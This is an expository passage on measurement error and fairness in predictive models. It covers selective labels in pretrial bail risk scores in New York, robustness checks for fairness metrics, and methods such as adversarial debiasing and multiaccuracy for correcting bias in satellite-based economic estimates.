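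Rambachan and colleagues take a welfare approach too, but keep prediction separate from the decision. In their model, a benevolent planner trains the most informative algorithm, with no fairness constraint, and gives extra weight to a disadvantaged group only when deciding whom to select. This remains the best policy even if the error in the recorded outcome depends on group membership, because biased data can still contain useful information. They recommend that regulators require private firms that may discriminate to fully disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule.

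The planner still needs to know how the recorded outcome relates to the one that matters. For instance, if the $1,801 difference were the same at every level of illness, a hospital could keep its cost predictions and add that amount to each Black patient's figure before ranking patients. To find that amount, it would first have to measure the error in its label.

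## Pretrial risk scores and outcomes seen only after release

A court that wants to predict pretrial misconduct has no outcome for defendants it keeps in jail. They cannot miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime, so nobody learns what they would have done if released. Researchers use the term selective labels for outcomes that exist only for people who received a particular decision, such as release or a loan. The hospital data did not have this problem because the hospital recorded every patient's costs, although costs were a poor measure of health.

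### Why released defendants are a poor sample

Selective labels would do little harm if judges released people at random or relied only on facts that are also in the risk model's data. But judges speak to defendants at a hearing and may learn things that are not recorded in that data.

Suppose two groups of 100 defendants have identical records, so a model that sees only the records must give everyone the same score. Judges learn a lot from the hearings in group A and detain mostly people who would commit misconduct if released, but they learn nothing from the hearings in group B.

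| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 80 | 80 |
| Released and committed misconduct | 24 | 24 |
| Detained | 20 | 20 |
| Detained and would have committed misconduct | 16 | 6 |
| Share of all defendants who would commit misconduct | 40% | 30% |
| Mean error of a 30% score, released defendants | 0 | 0 |
| Mean error of a 30% score, all defendants | −10 points | 0 |

A model trained on the released defendants predicts 30 per cent for everyone. In the court's records, the prediction error is the same for both groups, but among all defendants the score is 10 percentage points too low for group A and correct for group B.

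### Comparing people with the same misconduct potential

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) found a way to estimate what is missing from the records. They use "misconduct potential" to mean whether a defendant would fail to appear in court or be arrested for a new crime if released. They define an algorithm as discriminating against Black defendants if it recommends release less often for them than for white defendants with the same misconduct potential.

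This involves two comparisons, one among people who would commit misconduct and one among people who would not. The measure is a weighted average of the two differences in release rates (white minus Black):

Δ = (1 − m̄) × (difference among those who would not) + m̄ × (difference among those who would),

where m̄ is the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct. Equal error rates would require both differences to be zero. Δ can also be zero when the two differences have opposite signs and cancel, so it is a less demanding standard.

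Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, give a legal basis for this definition as it applies to judges' own decisions. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement excluded many Black employees and had little to do with productivity, so the employer's motive did not matter. Bail judges' legitimate aim is to release most defendants while limiting misconduct. Arnold and colleagues infer that defendants with the same misconduct potential should have the same chance of release.

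### The missing number

Nobody can tell which detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released, but the release rates in the definition depend only on averages. In New York City, about 20.5 per cent of all white defendants were released and then committed misconduct. The release rate among white defendants who would commit misconduct if released is this figure divided by m, their share of all white defendants. If m is 34.6 per cent, judges release 20.5 / 34.6 = 59 per cent of them. If m is 40 per cent, judges release 51 per cent.

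The other release rate also depends on m, the group's average misconduct risk. For white defendants, it is the share who were released and did not commit misconduct, about 56 per cent, divided by 1 − m. The court's records contain everything in these calculations except m.

An algorithm requires one more number for each group, because it would release some people whom judges detained. Let q be the share of a group that the algorithm would release, and h the share that it would release and that would commit misconduct. The algorithm's release rates are then

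h / m among those who would commit misconduct, and (q − h) / (1 − m) among those who would not.

An analyst can compute q by scoring everyone. That leaves m and h for each race, or four unknown numbers in all.

### Strict and lenient judges

New York's courts assign bail judges to shifts on a rotating schedule. Defendants arrested at the same time and place therefore get a strict or a lenient judge largely by chance, and each judge sees a similar mix of people. If one judge released everybody, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be m.

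No judge in New York releases every defendant, so Arnold and colleagues extrapolate from those who come closest. In an invented example, the misconduct rate among released defendants is 26 per cent for a judge who releases 70 per cent, 29 per cent for one who releases 80 per cent and 32 per cent for one who releases 90 per cent. A straight line through these points reaches 35 per cent at a release rate of 100 per cent, so the estimate of m is 35 per cent. The researchers estimate m separately for each race, and estimate h in the same way.

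The judge serves as an instrument. It is relevant because judges differ in how many people they release, and exogenous if the assignment is unrelated to defendants' misconduct potential and affects misconduct only through release. Centorrino and colleagues use an instrument to estimate a score function, but here the instrument recovers the average of an outcome that is missing for some people.

### Estimates for New York

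The 2021 study covers 595,186 cases heard by 268 judges between November 2008 and November 2013. Its algorithm combines many decision trees and uses 38 variables on criminal history, the current charge and age, but not race or gender. The researchers trained it on released defendants and set the cutoff to release 73 per cent of all defendants, the same share the judges released.

The extrapolated misconduct risk was 34.6 per cent for white defendants and 43.6 per cent for Black defendants, each with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. The table combines these figures with the estimates of h (22.6 and 21.3 per cent) and the algorithm's release rates.

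| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommends release | 78% | 68% |
| Recommended for release, of those who would commit misconduct | 65% | 49% |
| Recommended for release, of those who would not | 85% | 83% |
| Would commit misconduct, of those recommended for release | 29% | 31% |
| Would commit misconduct, of those recommended for detention | 56% | 70% |

Arnold and colleagues estimate Δ at 7.9 percentage points (standard error 0.7), about three quarters of the raw 10.4-point difference in release rates. A simpler regression-based score had a disparity of 6.7 points. The judges' own decisions had a disparity of 4.2 points by the same definition, so the algorithm's disparity was almost twice as large, even though the algorithm did not use race.

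Most of the 7.9-point difference comes from defendants who would commit misconduct. Among those who would return to court and stay out of trouble, Black defendants were about 2 points less likely than white defendants to get a favourable recommendation, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Applying the definition only to released defendants would have produced a disparity 1.2 points smaller, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Arnold and colleagues conclude that selection bias had little scope to affect this measure. Selection had a larger effect on the estimated level of risk. In a slightly different sample of cases from the same city, 27 per cent of released white defendants and 34 per cent of released Black defendants committed misconduct, well below the extrapolated figures for all defendants.

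### The same estimates under another standard

The last two rows of the table show a difference in the opposite direction. Among people with the same recommendation, Black defendants would commit misconduct more often than white defendants, so the algorithm is too lenient towards Black defendants by the standard of calibration. Arnold and colleagues report a difference in the same direction, although the estimate for people recommended for detention is imprecise.

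The group error gap is also negative. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024), a conventional linear score predicts an average risk of 31.1 per cent for white defendants and 34.1 per cent for Black defendants. These predictions are 3.5 percentage points below the extrapolated risk for white defendants and 9.5 points below it for Black defendants, a gap of −6 points. With a straight-line extrapolation, the gap is about −3 points.

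The lenient judges' decisions supply the missing outcomes but cannot show which rows of the table should be equal. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm that is non-discriminatory by their definition will generally still be biased by at least one other definition. They choose theirs because it fits their reading of discrimination law.

### Prior convictions and other inputs

The 2024 paper, which appeared in a journal in 2025, explains how a linear score produces such disparities. The researchers regress the score on race and misconduct potential, and the coefficient on race is their measure of discrimination. Because the score is a weighted sum of inputs, this coefficient is a weighted sum too:

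Δ = Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + …,

where βₖ is the weight on input k and Γₖ is the difference in that input between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential. A positive Δ now means a higher risk score for Black defendants. If a prior felony conviction adds 10 points to the score, and Black defendants are 5 percentage points more likely to have one than white defendants with the same misconduct potential, this input raises their average score by half a point.

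The score used 12 inputs, such as age, prior convictions and the type of charge. All of them differed between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential, though the evidence was weaker for drug charges. Nearly all raised Black defendants' scores, and the 12 inputs together produced a disparity of 2.5 points (standard error 0.3).

Arnold and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with racial bias in past policing and prosecution, which gives Black defendants more convictions than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. But even if every record is fair, average scores can differ between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential. Suppose that low-risk people have a 20 per cent chance of misconduct, high-risk people have a 60 per cent chance, and each person's score equals their chance. A quarter of white defendants and half of Black defendants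 are high-risk. Among people who would not commit misconduct, the average score is then 26 per cent for white defendants and 33 per cent for Black defendants.

This is the problem of reverse regression again, because if average risk differs between groups, an imperfect but calibrated score will generally show discrimination by this definition. The differences in inputs therefore reflect both biased records and differences in risk, which may result from discrimination elsewhere in society.

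### What the remedies cost

Arnold and colleagues offer three ways to remove the disparity:

- **Adjust the inputs.** Subtract Γₖ from each input for Black defendants, then fit the model. Any linear score built on the adjusted inputs has a disparity of zero.
- **Constrain the weights.** Choose the most accurate weights for which the sum of Γₖβₖ is zero.
- **Adjust the score.** Subtract the measured disparity from every Black defendant's score. This also works for models that are not linear.

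The first remedy resembles Komiyama and Shimao's method but removes only the part of each group difference that remains among people with the same misconduct potential.

Removing the disparity reduced accuracy only slightly. The conventional score had a mean squared error of 0.24 across all defendants. Refitting it to the extrapolated outcomes reduced the error by about 12.5 per cent, while refitting it and adjusting the inputs reduced the error by 12.1 per cent. The other two remedies were about as accurate. The researchers call this a "free lunch" because the adjusted scores are both fairer by their definition and more accurate than the conventional one.

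Correcting for selection produces the gain in accuracy, and the fairness adjustment slightly reduces it. The baseline was weak, because giving every defendant the estimated average risk of 39 per cent would also produce an error of about 0.24. The comparison also favours the new scores, because the researchers measure accuracy with the same extrapolated averages they use to fit the corrected model. That model therefore cannot do worse than the conventional one, and any mistake in the extrapolation may exaggerate the gain.

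All three remedies use race explicitly, which may reduce a court's liability for disparate impact but expose it to claims of disparate treatment. Arnold and colleagues describe the legal position as unclear. The third remedy would also widen the gap in prediction error between groups, because it lowers the scores of Black defendants, whose risk the conventional score already underpredicts more than it does that of white defendants.

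### Testing the assumptions

If lenient judges received easier cases, the extrapolation would fail. Arnold and colleagues checked whether defendants' characteristics predict how lenient their judge is, after accounting for the court and the time of the hearing. The associations were tiny. For example, defendants with a prior felony conviction got judges whose release rates were 0.02 percentage points lower. A joint test does not reject random assignment, but the p-values are fairly low, at 0.12 for all defendants and 0.09 for Black defendants.

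Judges must also affect misconduct only through whether they release a defendant. This assumption could fail if, for example, a strict judge set high bail and defendants who paid it came to court to get their money back. The strict judge's released defendants would then behave better for a reason unrelated to who they are. The researchers call the assumption "fundamentally untestable" but reasonable, and cite two studies that found no independent effect of the bail amount.

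Studies that compare judges often assume that a lenient judge releases everyone a strict judge would release. Arnold and colleagues tested this assumption and rejected it, especially for Black defendants. Their method does not need it, but does assume that the relationship between release rates and misconduct keeps its estimated shape up to a release rate of 100 per cent, where there are no data.

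The choice of shape affects some results more than others. Across three methods of extrapolation, estimates of Black defendants' average risk range from 39.4 to 43.6 per cent, while the algorithm's disparity ranges only from 7.9 to 8.6 points. In the 2024 paper, the disparity of the selection-corrected linear score, before any fairness adjustment, ranges from 2.1 to 4.2 points.

For the judges' own decisions, the researchers also calculated limits that don't require extrapolating to full release. When judges release 90 per cent of defendants, outcomes are unknown only for the other 10 per cent. The limits come from assuming either that none of those defendants would commit misconduct or that all of them would. This puts average risk between 27.7 and 37.7 per cent for white defendants and between 34.9 and 44.9 per cent for Black defendants, and the judges' disparity between 3.5 and 7.3 points.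 Using judges who release 80 per cent widens the disparity range to 2.1–9.2 points, which is still above zero.

The misconduct records may be biased. If the police arrest Black defendants for conduct they overlook in white defendants, two people who would behave identically can have different recorded misconduct potential. Like the hospital's cost records, these labels can differ from the target outcome. The instrument fills in missing labels but does not correct bias in the recorded ones. Arnold and colleagues stress that a disparity of zero would not show that bail decisions are free from the effects of discrimination in policing, housing or employment.

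Looking only at missed court dates provides a partial check, because they depend less on policing than rearrests do and are the only risk that New York law told judges to consider. The judges' disparity was 5.1 points for missed court dates alone, compared with 5.0 for rearrests alone. For violent rearrests the estimate was 6.8 points, but its standard error of 14.1 makes it uninformative.

### Bounds without an instrument

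When cases are not assigned at random, an analyst can still work out which values of a fairness measure are compatible with the records. In the 2024 sample, judges released 76 per cent of white defendants, of whom 27.1 per cent committed misconduct. If all white defendants were released, the misconduct rate would therefore be between 20.6 per cent, if none of those now detained committed misconduct, and 44.6 per cent, if all of them did. For Black defendants the range is 23.2 to 54.3 per cent. The conventional score's group error gap could then be anywhere from −31 to +24 points. With the narrower ranges from the judges who release 90 per cent, it lies between about −14 and +6. Both ranges for the gap include zero, so its sign is unknown without extrapolation.

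Causal sensitivity analysis applies this reasoning to more complicated problems. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) developed a general version that uses only the sensitive variable, the recorded outcome and the prediction. The analyst draws a diagram of how the data could be biased, then sets a limit on the bias, such as 5 per cent of labels being incorrect. A computer then searches for the smallest and largest values of the fairness measure among all causal models that fit the data and these assumptions.

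Assumptions about the errors in recorded outcomes can matter more than the amount of error. The researchers analysed a model trained on COMPAS, a dataset of American defendants that records reported reoffending. They first assumed that every reported offence was real but that some offences went unreported. If reporting is also unrelated to the model's prediction among people of the same group who reoffend, the false negative rate is known exactly. Suppose that 100 people reoffend, the model flags 70 of them, and police records contain a random 60 of the 100. The model will have flagged about 42 of those 60, so the false negative rate is still about 30 per cent. But if the police mostly catch people with long criminal records, and the model also relies on those records, the reported cases will make the model look better than it is.

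Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions give a false sense of security. They recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible, to see which ones the result depends on.

Small flaws in the data, especially in combination, can make a fairness test meaningless. The researchers trained a classifier to have equal error rates on Adult, a standard dataset in fairness research. When they allowed up to 5 per cent of labels to be wrong and up to 5 per cent of the population to be missing, the largest possible difference in error rates reached the maximum that the measure allows. This worst case is possible because error rates often depend on small groups. If women with the outcome make up 4 per cent of the population, errors in 5 per cent of the labels could affect all of them.

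Fawkes and colleagues checked 14 datasets that fairness researchers often use for three problems: poorly measured outcomes, selection, and other policies that affect the outcome, such as the interest rate a bank charges on a loan. Every dataset had at least one of these problems, and about 60 per cent had all three.

Across these datasets, measures based on how often predictions prove correct, which are close to calibration, were the most fragile. Measures that compare error rates were somewhat more robust, and statistical parity was the most robust. Even with selective labels, a court can calculate statistical parity exactly because it can score the people it detains. But statistical parity is robust because it ignores what the defendants would have done, so its robustness is not a reason to prefer it as a standard of fairness.

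## Satellite predictions whose errors follow a variable under study

Economists who study deforestation or poverty lack measurements for most of the places they study because surveys are expensive. Many of them instead use predictions from satellite images, which they put into a regression as if they were measurements. If the prediction errors are correlated with the variable under study, the regression estimates will be biased. Some economists have borrowed a method from fairness research to prevent this.

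Economists commonly estimate treatment effects using outcomes predicted from satellite data. *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes* (Rambachan, Singh and Viviano, 2024) surveyed leading economics journals from 2015 to 2024 for papers that measured outcomes remotely. In half of these papers, researchers trained a model on places with known outcomes, used it to predict outcomes elsewhere, and compared the average predictions for treated and untreated places. The rest took a similar approach without giving an explicit formula.

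### How prediction errors change a slope

Let Y be the true forest cover of a plot, X its distance from the nearest road and Ŷ = Y + ν the prediction, so that ν is the prediction error against the target outcome. The least squares slope of Ŷ on X is Cov(X, Ŷ) / Var(X). Substituting Y + ν for Ŷ gives

slope = Cov(X, Y) / Var(X) + Cov(X, ν) / Var(X).

The first term is the slope the researcher would get from true forest cover, and the second is the bias. In this invented example, the model sees too much forest near the road and too little far away:

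| Distance from road | True forest cover | Prediction error | Predicted forest cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 40% | +6 | 46% |
| 5 km | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 10 km | 60% | −6 | 54% |

True forest cover rises by 2 points with each kilometre of distance, but predicted cover rises by only 0.8. The covariance between distance and error is −20 and the variance of distance is 16.7, so the bias in the slope is −20/16.7, or about −1.2. The average error is zero, so a researcher who checked only the average would miss this bias.

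A fairness audit measures the same covariance, with the sensitive variable S in place of X. If X has two values, such as whether or not a village has an aid programme, the bias is the difference in mean error between the two groups. Suppose a wealth map overestimates wealth by 3 points in villages with the programme and by 1 point in the others. The programme then appears to raise wealth by 2 points more than it does.

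A correlation between X and ν makes X endogenous, even in a randomised trial. Random assignment makes the programme unrelated to villages' other characteristics, but the satellite model can still make different errors in villages with and without the programme.

### Why the errors follow X

*Remote Control* (Gordon, Ayers and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways the correlation can arise. One is that the treatment changes the errors. Farmers who receive cash might invest in irrigation and high-yield crops, which a model is more likely to mistake for forest. Another is that a separate factor affects both the treatment and the errors. Moist soil might make land look greener and also make its owner more likely to join a conservation scheme.

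The third is that the errors depend on the true outcome. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, show this in maps of household wealth in Africa, which overstate the wealth of poor places and understate that of rich ones. A model trained to minimise its squared error moves uncertain predictions towards the average. If predicted wealth equals k times true wealth plus a constant and random noise, the estimated effect of a randomised programme is k times the true effect. For least squares predictions, k equals R², the share of the variance in wealth that the model explains. The best wealth maps have an R² of almost 0.8, so even with these maps, a 10-point gain would be estimated as about 8 points.

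A yes-or-no outcome can shrink the estimated effect further. Suppose that 90 per cent of burnt fields and 20 per cent of unburnt fields look dark from above. In a region where farmers burn half their fields, a dark field has an 82 per cent chance of being burnt and a light one 11 per cent. A programme that reduces burning by 10 percentage points lowers the share of fields that look dark by 7 points (0.1 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.07). But the estimated reduction from a model trained in that region would be only 0.07 × (0.82 − 0.11), or 5 points. In a trial that paid Indian farmers not to burn their fields, Rambachan, Singh and Viviano estimate that the usual method understated the effect by 47 per cent.

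### Testing the errors on true labels

Bias from prediction errors is easier to measure than bias from an omitted variable, which is unobserved. In *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* (2025), Sanford, Ayers and colleagues propose finding the true outcome for a sample of places, for example by inspecting high-resolution images, and regressing the prediction errors on X. The slope of this regression, γ̂, estimates the bias, so subtracting it from the original slope corrects the estimate. In the road example, this gives 0.8 − (−1.2) = 2.

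The correction is a simple case of prediction-powered inference, which combines many predictions with a few true labels. In *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps*, Lu, Kluger and colleagues (2024) used it to study how forest cover in the United States varies with elevation. Their map had 67,968 points, and they had true labels for 500. The estimate from the map alone understated how much forest cover falls with elevation, and its confidence interval missed the true value. The corrected interval included the true value and was much narrower than the interval from the 500 labels alone.

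A test with few labels can miss a large bias. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, a test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a bias that is 2.8 times the standard error of γ̂. In a simulation with a bias of 0.025, Sanford and colleagues found that researchers would need more than 2,500 labels for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so a bias half as large would require about 10,000.

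The same test shows errors of this kind in the Global Forest Change data, a worldwide map of forest loss whose original paper has more than 10,000 citations. Gordon, Stone and colleagues compared the data with 2,000 hand-labelled pixels in Africa in *Debiasing Estimates of Global Forest Cover Loss*. Predicted forest loss fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to observed loss for each extra millimetre of rain a day. A conservation programme in places with 2 mm more rain a day would appear to prevent 1.8 points of forest loss even if it did nothing. The errors also varied with travel time to the nearest city and with deforestation nearby, but not detectably with elevation or slope. Rainfall explained less than 1 per cent of the variance in the errors, so a bias that matters for a regression can be very hard to see in the errors themselves.

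### Training against an adversary

Subtracting γ̂ corrects the slope but does not change the predictions. Sanford and colleagues mainly propose training a model whose errors do not follow X. They adapted adversarial debiasing, a method that three computer scientists proposed in 2018 to remove racial or gender bias from predictions.

The method trains two models together. The first predicts forest cover from satellite data. The second, the adversary, looks for a relationship between the first model's errors and X. Training rewards the first model for accurate predictions and penalises it when the adversary succeeds. It minimises

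Lₚ − αLₐ,

where Lₚ is the first model's loss, Lₐ is the adversary's loss and α is a weight that the researcher chooses.

The simplest adversary is the bias test itself, a linear regression of the errors on X. Let M be the mean squared prediction error and B the part of it that X explains. The adversary's loss is the unexplained part, M − B. If the first model's loss is M, the objective becomes

M − α(M − B) = (1 − α)M + αB.

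With α = 0, this is ordinary training. As α rises, training puts more weight on reducing the errors' correlation with X and less on accuracy. At α = 1, accuracy has no weight, so a model with large errors would score as well as an accurate one, provided that its errors were uncorrelated with X. Researchers therefore choose α by comparing accuracy and bias on labelled data not used in training.

Sanford and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data in which roads had no effect on forest cover. They gave 20,000 places random levels of forest cover with matching satellite data. They made the satellite data greener in places with a certain terrain, where roads were also less common. The standard model's predictions wrongly made roads appear to reduce forest cover. Subtracting γ̂ and training against an adversary both gave estimates centred on zero, although the adversary was given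 no information about terrain. With few labels, subtracting γ̂ gave the more precise estimates.

The second test used about 20,000 hand-labelled points in West Africa to estimate how forest cover varies with distance from a road. The standard model predicted too much forest near roads and too little far away, while the adversarially trained model's average error was close to zero at every distance. Both corrections recovered the estimate given by the full set of true labels, and this time the adversarial method was more precise. Raising α made a logistic regression slightly less accurate but a deep neural network more accurate, perhaps because the penalty kept the network from fitting noise.

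*Adversarial Debiasing for Parameter Recovery* (2026), the published version, states in its abstract that the approach "consistently matches or exceeds" existing methods. The 2025 draft is more cautious, reporting that a single training run does not always work well and that researchers sometimes do better with a standard model or with the hand-labelled points alone. The method also requires a new model for each research question, because removing the prediction error's correlation with distance from a road does not remove its correlation with rainfall.

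### An effect too small for the labels

*Remote Control* applies these methods to a published study of small-scale gold mining in Africa, which used the Global Forest Change data and found that higher gold prices increase deforestation in areas with suitable geology. Gordon and colleagues reproduced this result on a sample of 50,000 pixels, with a coefficient of 0.0018 and a standard error of 0.0004. They then had annotators inspect historical images of 2,000 pixels to measure the prediction errors.

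The estimated bias was 0.0013, which would account for most of the effect. But its standard error was 0.0050, so the test could reliably detect a bias only if it was at least about eight times as large as the effect. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, detecting a bias equal to the whole effect would take roughly 120,000 labelled pixels. The corrected 95 per cent confidence interval, −0.0070 to 0.0083, included both zero and the original estimate.

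Predictions from an adversarially trained model gave a much smaller coefficient, 0.0001, with a standard error of 0.00002. Gordon and colleagues consider this too precise because the standard error does not account for uncertainty about the model. They recommend also correcting such estimates with true labels. The correction gave an interval from −0.0049 to 0.0080, about 16 per cent narrower than the one without adversarial training but still too wide to show whether the coefficient is positive or negative.

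### From one variable to many

The bias test and the linear adversary check one kind of relationship with one variable. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, studied a broader condition. A model f is multiaccurate for a class of functions C if, for every function c in C,

E[c(x)(f(x) − y)] ≤ a,

where x is a person's characteristics, y is the true outcome and a is a small tolerance. The functions take values between −1 and 1, and the class usually contains the negative of each one, so that the condition limits errors in both directions. A function might equal 1 for women and 0 for everyone else, or it might be distance from a road on a rescaled axis.

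Testing the broader condition can reveal errors that checks on separate variables miss. Suppose scores are 4 points too low for Black women and white men and 4 points too high for Black men and white women, with equal numbers in each group. The errors are uncorrelated with race and with gender, but they are correlated with a function that equals 1 for Black women and 0 for everyone else. Similarly, a function that equals 1 for people near 50 and 0 for everyone else would reveal a score that disadvantages the middle-aged, even if its errors are uncorrelated with age.

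Kim and colleagues train an auditor, such as a decision tree, to predict the model's errors from people's characteristics, rather than listing every function in advance. If the auditor's predictions correlate with the errors, the method adjusts the scores accordingly and repeats the audit. In tests on photographs, medical diagnoses and incomes, this improved accuracy for minority groups even when the auditor was not given group membership, because other characteristics were correlated with it.

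A single multiaccurate map could serve many studies. If its errors were uncorrelated with distance from roads, rainfall and travel time, researchers could regress its predictions on any of these variables. But the class of functions used to define multiaccuracy would also have to include interactions between these variables and location, since errors might rise with rainfall in one country and fall with it in another.

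Larger classes need more labels, because a more flexible auditor is more likely to fit noise. Small groups need a stricter tolerance, because the error is averaged over the whole population. A tolerance of 0.01 allows a mean error of 0.2 in a group that makes up 5 per cent of that population.

Opposite errors can still cancel within a group. *Panprediction* (2025) gives an extreme example in which half the population has an outcome of 0 and half has an outcome of 1, and a model gets everyone wrong by predicting 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Yet if the only group checked is the whole population, the errors average zero and the model is perfectly multiaccurate. Multicalibration, as *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) defines it, is stricter and requires predictions to be calibrated within every group. The model fails this requirement because nobody with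 a prediction of 1 has an outcome of 1.

### Predictions as explanatory variables

Researchers also use predictions as regressors, for example to ask whether the tone of a speech affects how an audience reacts. The regressor is then X̂ = X + ν, where ν is the prediction error. Even if ν is purely random, X̂ is endogenous, as with noisy records of schooling.

Burtch, McFowland and colleagues (2023), in *EnsembleIV*, create instruments from the prediction model itself. Each decision tree in a random forest makes its own prediction of X. One tree's prediction Z can serve as an instrument for another's, X̂, because both are related to the truth. But trees trained on the same data tend to make similar errors, so Z is usually correlated with ν. The researchers measure this correlation on labelled data and replace the instrument with

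Z − X̂ × Cov(Z, ν) / Cov(X̂, ν),

which is uncorrelated with ν by construction. Econometricians normally have to argue that an instrument is exogenous, but here the labels make the relevant errors visible.

In one simulation, the predicted variable was whether a bank's customer opened a deposit account, and its true effect was 0.5. The uncorrected estimate was 0.28, and the corrected estimates ranged from 0.35 to 0.44, depending on how the researchers selected instruments. The method therefore removed about a third to three quarters of the bias. An estimate from the 4,500 labelled customers alone was almost exactly right on average but about twice as variable.

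In *When Predictions Become Regressors*, Canen and Enamorado (2026) propose a method that needs no labels and also works with text measures from language models. They randomly split a collection of documents into two parts, match each document in one part with the most similar document in the other, and use the match's score as the instrument. When they reanalysed about 544,000 speeches in German state parliaments, the estimated reduction in applause for speeches on topics associated with women grew from 0.100 to 0.138 on a logarithmic scale.

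The method assumes that the errors in matched documents are independent, which is doubtful if one language model scores both. A model that mistakes sarcasm for praise in one speech will probably do so in a similar one. In a simulation where all documents shared a source of error, the correction barely helped. The method also treats the model's average score for a text as the true value. If a language model consistently rates women's speeches as more emotional than identical speeches by men, the correction does not remove that bias.

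### Sound labels and fair treatment

The labels in a validation sample can also be wrong. The annotators in *Remote Control* had to judge from images whether vegetation was more than 5 metres tall and covered at least 30 per cent of a pixel, and for the early years they often had only coarse images. Earlier research found that the Global Forest Change data misclassify tree plantations as forests. If annotators make the same mistake, comparing the data with their labels will not reveal the error, just as recorded costs did not reveal Black patients' illnesses.

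The labels must also represent the places under study. In the crop-burning example, a dark field has an 82 per cent chance of being burnt in a region where farmers burn half their fields, but only a 33 per cent chance in a region where they burn a tenth. A model validated in the first region would greatly overpredict burning in the second. Rambachan, Singh and Viviano avoid this problem by assuming that burnt fields look the same from above in both regions. This assumption is more plausible when the same satellite takes the pictures, though differences in soil or crops could still make it false.

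Even with perfect labels, removing the correlation protects an estimate from bias but doesn't ensure that people are treated fairly. Suppose a government uses a wealth map to choose the poorest hundred villages for aid. If the map overstates one village's wealth by 20 points and understates its neighbour's by 20, the errors cancel in a regression on distance from a road, but the first village may still lose its aid. Subtracting γ̂ doesn't change any village's predicted wealth. Pettersson and colleagues' simplest correction, which reverses the shrinkage by subtracting a constant and dividing by k, changes every prediction but keeps the villages in the same order. The government would get an accurate estimate of the programme's average effect but would still send aid to the same hundred villages.
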